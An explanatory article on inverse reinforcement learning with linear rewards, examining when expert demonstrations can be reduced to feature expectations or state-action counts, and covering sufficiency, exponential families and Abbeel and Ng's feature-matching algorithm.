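# Sufficient statistics of expert demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards

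## Demonstrations, linear rewards and feature expectations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of an expert's behaviour to infer what reward the expert is pursuing. Each recording, called a demonstration or trajectory, is one sequence of the states the expert passed through and the actions it took there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead specifies a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well.

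Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two reasons to care about the inverse problem, which were to copy a skill and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Inferring a reward to copy a skill makes sense when people can do a task more easily than they can write a reward function for it. Driving is the usual example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of pedestrians and the kerb, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and a reward function would have to put a number on each of these. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify those numbers.

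Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

Many methods first reduce the demonstrations to a short list of numbers. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, add up each feature along each trajectory, and average the totals over all trajectories. After that, they use only these averages, not the trajectories themselves.

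### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices in a world that may be partly random. It has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite in most of the theory. An initial distribution I(s) gives the probability of starting in state s, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also includes a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ.

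A policy π describes behaviour: π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the probability of a particular trajectory is a product with one factor for each thing that had to happen:

P(τ) = I(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The agent controls only the π factors. The others belong to the environment and stay the same whatever reward the agent is after.

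The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a process never ends. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses endless trajectories and so requires γ to be below 1. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also allows γ = 1, which makes the return an undiscounted sum, as long as the process stops after a finite number of steps.

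Two value functions record how good a policy is from a given point onwards. V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π, and Q_π(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a and follows π after that. Each determines the other:

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q_π(s, a)

These are the Bellman equations. Replacing the average over actions in the second equation with a maximum gives the optimal value functions, V∗ and Q∗, which measure the best return any policy could get. An action is optimal in a state if it maximises Q∗ there, and a policy is optimal if it takes only such actions. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can achieve the highest expected return from the start and still fail this definition, because it would choose badly in some state it never reaches.

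### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the observer is given the dynamics and the expert's behaviour and has to learn the reward function (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Theorists often assume that the observer sees the expert's whole policy, or the exact expectations it produces, which is the population level. In practice the observer has a finite number of trajectories, and anything computed from them is an average at the sample level.

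One reason to learn a reward rather than copy the expert's actions is that a reward can also apply in situations the expert never demonstrated. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no action to copy at a junction the expert never visited. If it has instead learned that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

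Many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong reward is acceptable if the observer only wants to imitate the expert, provided that it leads to the right behaviour, but not if the observer wants to learn the expert's actual preferences.

The observer also needs an assumption about how the expert turns a reward into choices. Three such models cover most of the literature.

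- An exactly optimal expert takes only actions that maximise Q∗.
- A soft-optimal expert maximises expected return plus β times the entropy of its action choices, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions.
- A Boltzmann expert picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their optimal long-run value Q∗, a value that takes every later choice to be perfect.

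The two randomising models exist because people do not behave as the first model assumes. Rawat and Rust observe that each state in a typical decision process has a single best action. An exactly optimal expert would therefore take the same action every time it reached a given state. Real people in the same recorded situation make different choices, and under strict optimality the observer would have to treat most of those choices as impossible.

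### Linear rewards and feature counts

A reward function with a separate unknown number for every state and action is usually too much to learn from a modest set of demonstrations. The common remedy is a linear reward,

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_kφ_k(s, a),

in which the observer knows the features φ and only the weights θ are unknown. In driving, one feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might equal 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. The weights then say how much the driver minds the first and likes the second. Abbeel and Ng keep every feature between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so that no single reward exceeds 1 in size. They define their features on states alone, and note that features of states and actions together cause no extra difficulty.

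In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent moves in the four compass directions on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divide the grid into 64 square regions and give each region one feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Assuming that the reward is linear in these features reduces the number of unknowns from 16,384, one per cell, to 64.

The feature count of a trajectory is the sum of the feature vectors along it:

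f(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

With γ = 1, the feature count is an ordinary total. A car that spends 30 of its 200 recorded steps in the middle lane has an undiscounted count of 30 for that feature. With γ below 1, the count also depends on when those 30 steps occurred, because earlier steps have more weight.

The feature expectation μ(π) is the expected feature count under policy π, so μ(π) = E_π[f(τ)]. It matters because of a short calculation, which Abbeel and Ng carry out for the discounted case:

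E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= θ·E_π[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = θ·μ(π)

The first line substitutes the linear reward. The second moves θ outside the expectation, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step of every trajectory. The argument holds for any policy π, optimal or not, and also for γ = 1 when the process has a last step. The expected return of any policy is therefore the inner product of θ and its feature expectation μ, so two policies with the same μ have the same expected return for every θ. Algorithms that imitate an expert by matching its μ rely on this.

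An observer with m demonstrations estimates the expert's μ by the empirical average, μ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ f(τᵢ). If the trajectories have no natural end, the observer has to truncate them, and discounting keeps the resulting error small. Abbeel and Ng keep this error below any chosen ε by truncating at the step H where γᴴ = ε(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is a little over 900 steps.

### The occupancy measure

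A fuller summary of behaviour sits between the raw trajectories and the feature expectation. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted if γ is below 1:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The definition of μ adds up features step by step through time. Collecting the terms by state and action instead gives

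μ(π) = Σ_s,a ρ_π(s, a) φ(s, a)

So μ is a linear function of the occupancy measure: multiply each entry of ρ by the features of that state and action, and add. The same regrouping shows that the expected return is Σ_s,a ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), and this holds for every reward function on states and actions, linear in the features or not. Skalse and Abate use it to split the evaluation of a policy into two steps. The step from policy to occupancy measure may be complicated but does not involve the reward, and the step from occupancy measure to return is linear. (They let rewards depend on the next state as well, and so keep one entry for each state, action and next state. When the transition probabilities are fixed, averaging the reward over next states leads back to the simpler version.)

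How much information is lost in reducing the occupancy measure ρ to μ depends on the features. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, with four actions in each of 16,384 cells, ρ has 65,536 entries and μ has 64. An agent that paces in one corner of a region can have the same μ as an agent that wanders all over it. If every state-action pair instead has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then μ is the same as ρ, and the only information lost is what was lost in reducing whole trajectories to expected visits.

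### A two-choice example

A very small decision problem can show what feature counts cannot distinguish. At the start, the agent chooses between action a, which lets the episode continue, and action b, which ends it. The single feature is 0 for both actions, so neither has any reward of its own.

In the deterministic version, action a always leads to state L. There the agent takes either action c, with feature 1, or action d, with feature 0, and the episode ends. In the random version, action a leads to either L or another state, R, each with probability 1/2. The only action in R is e, which has feature 0 and also ends the episode.

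Since there is only one feature, θ is a single number, and the observer compares two hypotheses about it. Under θ = 0 the expert does not care about the feature. Under θ = ln 3, about 1.10, the expert likes it. The odd-looking value keeps the arithmetic clean for experts that choose by exponentials, because the exponential of ln 3 is 3. With γ = 1, these are all the trajectories that can occur:

| Version | Trajectory | Feature count | Return if θ = 0 | Return if θ = ln 3 |
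|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic | a, L, c | 1 | 0 | ln 3 |
| Deterministic | a, L, d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | a, L, c | 1 | 0 | ln 3 |
| Random | a, L, d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | a, R, e | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting would change only the rows that end in c. That action comes one step after the start, so its count would be γ instead of 1.

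If θ = ln 3, the value of reaching L is ln 3, because the agent can take c there. At the start, action a therefore has value ln 3 in the deterministic version and half that, about 0.55, in the random one, while b has value 0 in both. If θ = 0, all values are 0.

Now let the expert choose a with probability p and, once in L, choose c with probability q. In the deterministic version, the occupancy measure puts p on taking a at the start and pq on taking c in L. Only c has a non-zero feature, so μ = pq. In the random version, the expert reaches L half as often, so μ = pq/2. In either version, an expert that chooses a half the time and then always chooses c (p = 1/2, q = 1) has the same μ as one that always chooses a and then chooses c half the time (p = 1, q = 1/2). Their expected returns are therefore equal for every θ, although an observer with enough recordings could tell them apart by their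 behaviour.

Different single trajectories can also have the same feature count. In the random version, a count of 0 can mean that the expert ended the episode at once (b), reached L and turned down the feature (a, L, d), or landed in R by chance and had no choice to make (a, R, e). These seem to be quite different evidence about whether the expert likes the feature, yet ten recordings of any one of them have the same average count of 0. This raises the question of what else in the demonstrations an observer can discard after recording the average feature count.

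## What it means for a summary to be sufficient

Statistics has an exact notion of a summary that loses no relevant evidence. Suppose the probability of some data x depends on an unknown parameter θ, and let T(x) be a number or list of numbers that an observer computes from x. T is a sufficient statistic for θ if the probability splits into two factors,

p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x),

where g involves the data only through T, and h does not involve θ at all. This is the Fisher–Neyman factorisation. With x fixed and θ varying, p(x | θ) is the likelihood of θ. Two data sets with the same T have the same likelihood up to a constant factor, so they are the same evidence about θ.

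Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and ten tosses give seven heads. Each sequence with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. There are 120 such sequences, so given seven heads, each has probability 1/120 whatever the value of θ. The order of the tosses therefore gives no further information about θ, and the number of heads is sufficient.

A Bayesian observer uses data to update a prior distribution over θ to a posterior. In Bayesian terms, T is sufficient if T alone leads to the same posterior as the full data, for every prior. With the coin, the posterior is proportional to the prior times θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which again depends on the flips only through the number of heads. The definition requires this for every prior because an observer already certain of θ would reach the same posterior from any summary. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) states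 that the two definitions agree when θ has finitely many components. A list of reward weights meets this condition.

The full sequence of tosses is also sufficient, but it doesn't condense the data. The pair of numbers that counts heads in the first five tosses and heads in the last five is sufficient too. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. A statistic T is minimal sufficient if it takes the same value on two data sets x and y exactly when the ratio p(x | θ) / p(y | θ) is the same for all θ. For ten tosses with k heads and ten tosses with j heads, the ratio is (θ/(1 − θ))ᵏ⁻ʲ, which is constant only if k = j, so the number of heads is minimal. If two data sets have the same summary but their likelihood ratio changes with θ, the summary is not sufficient.

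Which summary is sufficient depends on the model. Suppose instead that the first toss is fair and each later toss repeats the previous result with probability θ. The sequences HHHHHTTTTT and HTHTHTHTHT both have five heads, but the first has likelihood ½θ⁸(1 − θ) and the second ½(1 − θ)⁹. The number of heads now carries little information about θ, and the number of repeats is sufficient.

Sufficiency also depends on what the observer wants to learn. Suppose the first five tosses come from coin A and the last five from coin B, and the observer's prior treats the two coins as unrelated. The number of heads in the first five tosses is then enough to learn A's bias, but not both biases. Sufficiency can also depend on the method of estimation. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) points out that a statistic sufficient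 for maximum likelihood may not be sufficient for other estimators.

### Inference, return and policy choice

In inverse reinforcement learning, people also call a summary "enough" in senses other than statistical sufficiency. Most often, they mean that μ determines return for every θ. In that sense it "suffices" to match feature expectations, as *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts it, although many policies usually match them. This is a population-level fact about μ that involves no likelihood and no assumption about how the expert chooses. It does not establish whether the average over a finite sample contains all the sample's evidence about θ.

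Choosing a good policy can require even less. In the deterministic two-choice example, every positive θ makes a followed by c the best policy, so an observer who only wants to act well in that environment needs only the sign of θ. More generally, an observer with a posterior over θ can rank policies by expected return using only the posterior mean, because the return of π averaged over the posterior is E[θ]·μ(π). The posterior mean has just one component per feature, but the observer normally needs the likelihood to compute it and cannot recover the rest of the posterior from it.

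"Demonstration sufficiency" is a different matter again, since it concerns how much data the observer has and not how the observer compresses it. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a robot can stop requesting demonstrations. In their main definition, the robot has enough when

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α,

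where D is the set of demonstrations so far, ε is the largest acceptable regret and α is the required confidence. Regret here is how far the robot's policy falls short of the best possible return, as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and a random one. In simulations on a five-by-five grid with four features, the robot's upper bound on its regret came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. A single demonstration can have a perfectly good sufficient statistic and still be far too little data. Equally, a million demonstrations do not make an insufficient summary sufficient.

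### From trajectories to a single feature vector

An observer can compress demonstrations in stages. In the table, each summary is coarser than the one above it.

| Summary | What the observer keeps | What the observer can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered trajectories | Every state and action, in sequence | Nothing is missing |
| Transition counts | How often action a in state s led to state s′ | The order of events, and which recording they came from |
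| State-action counts | How often the expert took action a in state s | Where the environment sent the expert after each action |
| State-by-state feature expectations | The expected feature count from each state onwards | Which actions produced the features |
| Total feature vector | The expected feature count from the start | Which states the features came from |

The first three summaries come straight from the recordings. The last two are expectations under a policy, so the observer has to estimate them. One way is to estimate the policy as π̂(a | s) = N(s, a)/N(s), where N(s, a) is the state-action count and N(s) is the number of recorded choices in state s. The observer then uses the known dynamics to compute the expected feature count from each state, and averages over starting states to get μ. The usual shortcut is to take the empirical average μ̂ directly. With γ = 1 this also depends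 only on the state-action counts:

μ̂ = (1/m) Σ_s,a N(s, a) φ(s, a)

The two estimates of μ can differ in a small sample, because μ̂ includes whatever luck the expert had with the recorded transitions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) considers an observer who sees only a summary of each path and wants a posterior over θ. The likelihood of a summary is then a sum over all the paths that could have produced it. The resulting posterior is valid even if the summary is not sufficient, but on average it is less informative than the posterior from the full paths.

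### Why state-action counts are sufficient

Suppose the expert follows a stationary Markov policy π_θ, which means that its action probabilities depend on the current state and on θ, but not on the time or on earlier events. Suppose also that the observer knows the dynamics. The probability of m independent trajectories is a product of starting probabilities, action probabilities and transition probabilities. Grouping the action probabilities by state and action gives

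P(D | θ) = [Π_s,a π_θ(a | s)^N(s,a)] · [Π I(s₀) · Π T(s′ | s, a)],

where the products in the second bracket run over all recorded starts and transitions. The first bracket depends on the data only through the state-action counts. The second does not involve θ, because the environment behaves the same way whatever reward the expert is after. This is exactly the Fisher–Neyman factorisation, so the state-action counts are sufficient for θ.

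The proof assumes nothing about how θ determines the policy, so it covers both soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts, and the reward does not have to be linear. Trinh and colleagues' likelihood, for example, is a product of Boltzmann choice probabilities over state-action pairs, so their robot could discard the order of its demonstrations without changing its posterior.

However, the observer must already know the dynamics, T. An expert who plans ahead chooses actions partly by where they are likely to lead, so π_θ depends on T as well as θ. An observer who has to learn T from the same recordings therefore also needs the transition counts. *Longitudinal Network Models and Permutation-Uniform Markov Chains* (Schwartz, Petrović and Kaul, 2021) gives the corresponding result for an ordinary Markov chain, which has states but no actions: given the starting state, the matrix of transition counts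 is sufficient for the transition probabilities.

The other essential assumption is that the policy does not change over time. With a fixed deadline, the best action can depend on how much time is left. A traveller who has to be home by midnight may take the scenic road from a junction at nine o'clock and the motorway from the same junction at eleven. The likelihood then contains a separate probability π_θ,t(a | s) for each time t, so the observer needs a separate count N_t(s, a) for each t. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bases its estimates on separate counts for each stage of a finite-horizon problem, and merges the stages only if the process is the same at all of them.

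An observer can test these assumptions only before discarding the data that would reveal a violation. In *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, Anderson and Goodman (1957) derived tests of whether a chain's transition probabilities stay constant over time and whether the next state depends on more than the present one. An observer who has kept only the merged state-action counts cannot run either test on the expert's choices.

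Feature expectations can hold as much information as state-action counts if there are enough features. With one indicator feature for each state-action pair, μ is the occupancy measure ρ. At the population level, ρ determines a stationary policy in every state the expert visits:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b)

If ρ in state L is 3/8 for action c and 1/8 for action d, the expert chooses c there three times out of four. In a state the expert never visits, the formula becomes 0/0 and the data don't determine the policy. For sampled trajectories with γ = 1, multiplying μ̂ by the number of trajectories gives the state-action counts, so μ̂ is sufficient, but it is as long as the full table of counts.

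### Exponential families

A summary with one number per unknown weight would be much more convenient. Exponential families are the models that allow this in general. Their probabilities have the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ)),

where η(θ) is a list of functions of the parameter and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factorisation shows at once that T is sufficient. For n independent observations, the exponents add up, so the sum of the T values is sufficient however large n is. The coin is an example, with T equal to the number of heads and η(θ) = log(θ/(1 − θ)).

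As long as no action has probability zero, the likelihood of state-action counts also has this form, because the product of action probabilities equals exp(Σ_s,a N(s, a) log π_θ(a | s)). But the list T may be far longer than θ. In the random version of the two-choice example, the expert chooses a with probability p and, in L, chooses c with probability q. If n_a, n_c and n_d are the numbers of times it takes actions a, c and d in m recordings, the likelihood is proportional to

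pⁿᵃ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁿᵃ qⁿᶜ (1 − q)ⁿᵈ.

A single weight θ determines both p and q, but the observer may need up to three counts to compute the likelihood. A model like this one, whose shortest exponential form has more statistics than parameters, is called a curved exponential family. The name refers to the curve or curved surface that η(θ) traces through a higher-dimensional space as θ varies.

Even a very simple expert can produce one. Take an expert who ignores the future and picks action a in state s with probability exp(θ·φ(s, a))/Z_θ(s), where Z_θ(s) is the sum of the exponentials over the available actions. The log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

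θ·Σ_s,a N(s, a) φ(s, a) − Σ_s N(s) log Z_θ(s).

The first term needs only the total feature vector. The second needs the number of visits to each state, because states that offer different actions usually have different normalisers Z. Schwartz and colleagues state a related result for Markov chains whose transition probabilities have an exponential form. The probability of a whole path forms an exponential family with the same parameter if and only if every state has the same normaliser, which follows from earlier work by Küchler and Sørensen. They describe equal normalisers as sufficient but not necessary for a short summary. In some decision problems, the normalisers differ between states but cancel along each trajectory.

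Short sufficient summaries are rare outside exponential families. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem states that, under regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic for independent, identically distributed observations can keep a fixed length as the sample grows only if the model is an exponential family.

- The set of possible outcomes must not depend on θ. If observations are uniform between 0 and θ, the largest observation is sufficient for any sample size, yet the family is not exponential. Harold Jeffreys omitted this condition when he stated the theorem, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out.
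- For continuous data, the statistic must be reasonably smooth. Otherwise an observer could interleave the decimal digits of many numbers and store them all in one. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, proved a version for the real line in which T is locally Lipschitz, meaning that over any small region T changes at a bounded rate.

Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, proved a version for countable sets in which every outcome has positive probability. If the family is not exponential, there is an infinite collection of samples on which any sufficient statistic must preserve everything except the order of the observations.

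In inverse reinforcement learning, the theorem's independent observations are whole trajectories. An exactly optimal expert violates the condition that the possible outcomes be the same for every θ, because changing θ can make some trajectories impossible. For a randomising expert in a finite decision process, the state-action counts already form a summary of fixed length, so the remaining question is whether a shorter summary, with one number per weight, is also sufficient.

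### When the average feature count is sufficient

For the average feature count, this question has an exact answer in a simple setting. Suppose there are finitely many possible trajectories, all with positive probability for every θ, and feature counts are whole numbers. The average feature count is sufficient for samples of every size if and only if

P(τ | θ) = h(τ) exp(η(θ)·f(τ) − A(θ)).

The "if" part again follows from the factorisation. For the converse, sufficiency means that the likelihood ratio of any two samples with the same size and total feature count does not depend on θ. Because this holds for all such pairs, the part of log P(τ | θ) that varies with θ must be a linear function of f(τ), plus a term common to all trajectories.

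If the feature count is sufficient, the relative odds of two trajectories with the same count cannot depend on θ. In the deterministic two-choice example, ending at once (b) and declining the feature (a, L, d) both have a count of 0, so the odds of declining relative to ending at once, p(1 − q)/(1 − p), must stay constant as θ changes. They do with a soft-optimal expert, because in a deterministic environment without discounting, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)/β).

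In the random version, an expert that chooses a can reach L and decline the feature (a, L, d) or land in R by chance (a, R, e). These outcomes have probabilities p(1 − q)/2 and p/2, so their ratio is 1 − q. This ratio is constant in θ only if the expert's choice in L does not depend on how much it likes the feature. The average feature count is therefore not sufficient for any expert that takes c more often when θ is higher. It treats the two outcomes alike, although declining the feature is evidence against liking it and landing in R by chance is not.

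Some of the literature uses the term without these conditions. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, Bogert and Doshi (2021) write that many algorithms use feature expectations to "provide sufficient statistics of a demonstration". At that point, they have assumed only that the expert follows an optimal policy, and under that assumption the claim is false in general. In the random two-choice example, ten recordings of (a, L, d) would rule out θ = ln 3 for an optimal expert and ten recordings of (a, R, e) would not, although both sets average 0. The claim does hold for a model they introduce later, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, because that model has the required exponential form.

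Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the weaker claim that the average feature count "effectively summarizes" the expert's behaviour. (The paper has a 2026 copyright line but cites nothing later than 2013, so it is probably much older.) They justify the claim by noting that the average shows which features the expert often visits, and they use the claim to motivate feature matching. Feature matching relies on μ determining the return, which requires no model of how the expert chooses.

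## Matching the expert's return

In a known environment, a learner that only has to match the expert's return needs nothing from the demonstrations beyond the expert's feature expectation.

### The guarantee and its converse

Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectation. The expected return of any policy π is θ·μ(π), so the gap between the learner's return and the expert's is

θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E = θ·(μ(π) − μ_E).

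If the two vectors are equal, the gap is zero for every θ. If they are a distance ε apart, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖θ‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ = ‖θ‖₂ ε,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. No smaller bound would cover every θ, because a θ that points along the difference between the vectors reaches this one. A second inequality, due to Hölder, bounds the same gap by the sum of the absolute weights times the largest difference in any single feature. The choice between the two affects how many demonstrations a learner needs when there are many features.

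The guarantee requires the learner and the expert to have the same starting distribution and dynamics. In a different city, an expert with the same θ would usually have a different μ.

Conversely, a policy's expected returns under k linearly independent weight vectors determine μ, where k is the number of features. If the weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W and the returns form a vector v, then v = Wμ, so μ = W⁻¹v. In the simplest case, each weight vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the returns are the components of μ. Knowing μ is therefore the same as knowing the expected return for every θ.

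No shorter linear summary of μ is sufficient in general. If a matrix A has fewer than k rows, some non-zero vector d satisfies Ad = 0. Two policies whose feature expectations differ by a non-zero multiple of d then have the same summary Aμ but different returns under θ = d. Such policies don't always exist. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, for example, every cell lies in exactly one of the 64 regions. The 64 components of μ therefore always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so any 63 of them determine the last.

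### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

To use the guarantee, a learner has to find a policy whose feature expectations μ match the expert's. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can compute the best policy for any reward and the feature expectations of any policy. The max-margin version of their algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start with any policy π₀ and compute μ(π₀).
2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
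3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it and its feature expectation to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 produces a guess at the expert's reward by finding the widest gap between μ_E and the points already found, which is the problem a support vector machine solves.

When the algorithm stops, every allowed weight vector has some policy on the list whose return is within ε of the expert's, but the learner doesn't know the true weights and so can't tell which policy to use. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having a person pick an acceptable policy or having the learner mix the policies. To mix them, the learner finds the weighted average of their feature expectations that is closest to μ_E. At the start of each episode, it picks one policy at random, using the averaging weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations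 equal the weighted average, which is within ε of μ_E, so the guarantee applies. With k features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

The projection version replaces the optimisation in step 2 with simple arithmetic. It keeps one point μ̄ and takes w = μ_E − μ̄ as the next guess at the reward weights. After finding the best policy for that guess, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectation.

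The algorithm finishes the deterministic two-choice example in one round. Suppose the expert always chooses a and then chooses c half the time, so μ_E = 1/2. The learner starts with the policy that chooses b, which ends the episode immediately and has μ = 0. Its first guess at the weight is w = 1/2, and under any positive weight the best policy is a followed by c, with μ = 1. Since μ_E lies on the line between 0 and 1, the algorithm stops. Its mixture chooses b half the time and a followed by c the other half. This earns exactly what the expert earns for every θ, although the expert never chooses b. The algorithm hasn't found θ, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may never recover the true reward.

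A mixture that picks a policy at random at the start of each episode can be awkward to deploy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem of Syed, Bowling and Schapire that any mixture can be replaced by one stationary policy with the same μ. To find this policy, the learner averages the occupancy measures of the mixture's policies, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the earlier formula to recover a policy from the averaged ρ.

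### How many iterations and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) )

iterations. Zahavy and colleagues later showed that the projection version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimisation. That method minimises a function over a many-sided region by repeatedly moving towards whichever corner currently looks best. Here the region is the set of achievable feature expectations, the corners come from deterministic policies, and finding the best corner means solving an ordinary decision problem. They also added "away steps", which take weight off earlier policies that no longer help. With k and γ held fixed, the number of iterations then grows only as log(1/ε) instead of roughly 1/ε².

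A real learner has only the empirical average μ̂. For it to come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough. The number of states does not appear in this formula, which is a large part of the appeal of reducing demonstrations to features. The number it gives can still be enormous. Take 64 features and γ = 0.99, so that the largest possible return is 100. To come within 10 of the expert with 95% probability, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations.

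### The grid and driving experiments

In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer trajectories. On their 128-by-128 grid, each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction, and each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward. When μ_E was known exactly, the two versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. When they estimated μ_E from samples, the learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories. Telling the learner in advance which regions had rewards reduced the number further.

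A baseline that copied the expert's action in every cell it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories than feature matching. Two other baselines applied the expert's action frequencies across a whole region and never matched the expert, because a good route needs different moves in different cells of the same region. The comparison somewhat favours feature matching. Abbeel and Ng's learner planned with the exact dynamics, which the copying baselines did not use, and its score was the true return of the best policy it produced, which a user who doesn't know the reward could not select by return.

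The second experiment used a highway simulator in which the car always drove faster than the surrounding traffic. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The features recorded the car's position (one of three lanes or the verge on either side) and its distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 iterations, a person picked a policy by inspection. The table gives two of the features, which can be read as shares of driving time.

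| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Right lane, expert | Right lane, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 |
| Nasty (hits other cars) | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 |
| Middle lane, ignores traffic | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The learner's collision figures are close to the expert's in every style. The lane figures match less closely in the nasty style, where the expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced every style qualitatively. They could not report a return because nobody had specified a reward for any style.

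### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. A learner that matches a bad driver's μ, for example, will also drive badly.

Their alternative uses one extra piece of knowledge, which is whether each feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad ones, the designer can assume that every weight is non-negative, and the weights can be scaled to sum to 1. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who picks the weights, and tries to achieve

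v∗ = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E],

where ψ is a mixture of policies and w ranges over the allowed weights. This is the largest advantage over the expert that the learner can secure whatever the true weights are.

The value v∗ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses w first, and the learner can then play the best policy for that reward, which does at least as well as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v∗ is positive, and the learner is certain to outperform the expert without knowing the weights. The learner still takes only the estimate of μ_E from the demonstrations.

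The advantage depends on knowing the features' signs. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature forces v∗ to zero. Any gain on a feature is an equal loss on its negative, so the opponent can always find weights under which the learner gains nothing. The learner can then guarantee only that it matches the expert's return.

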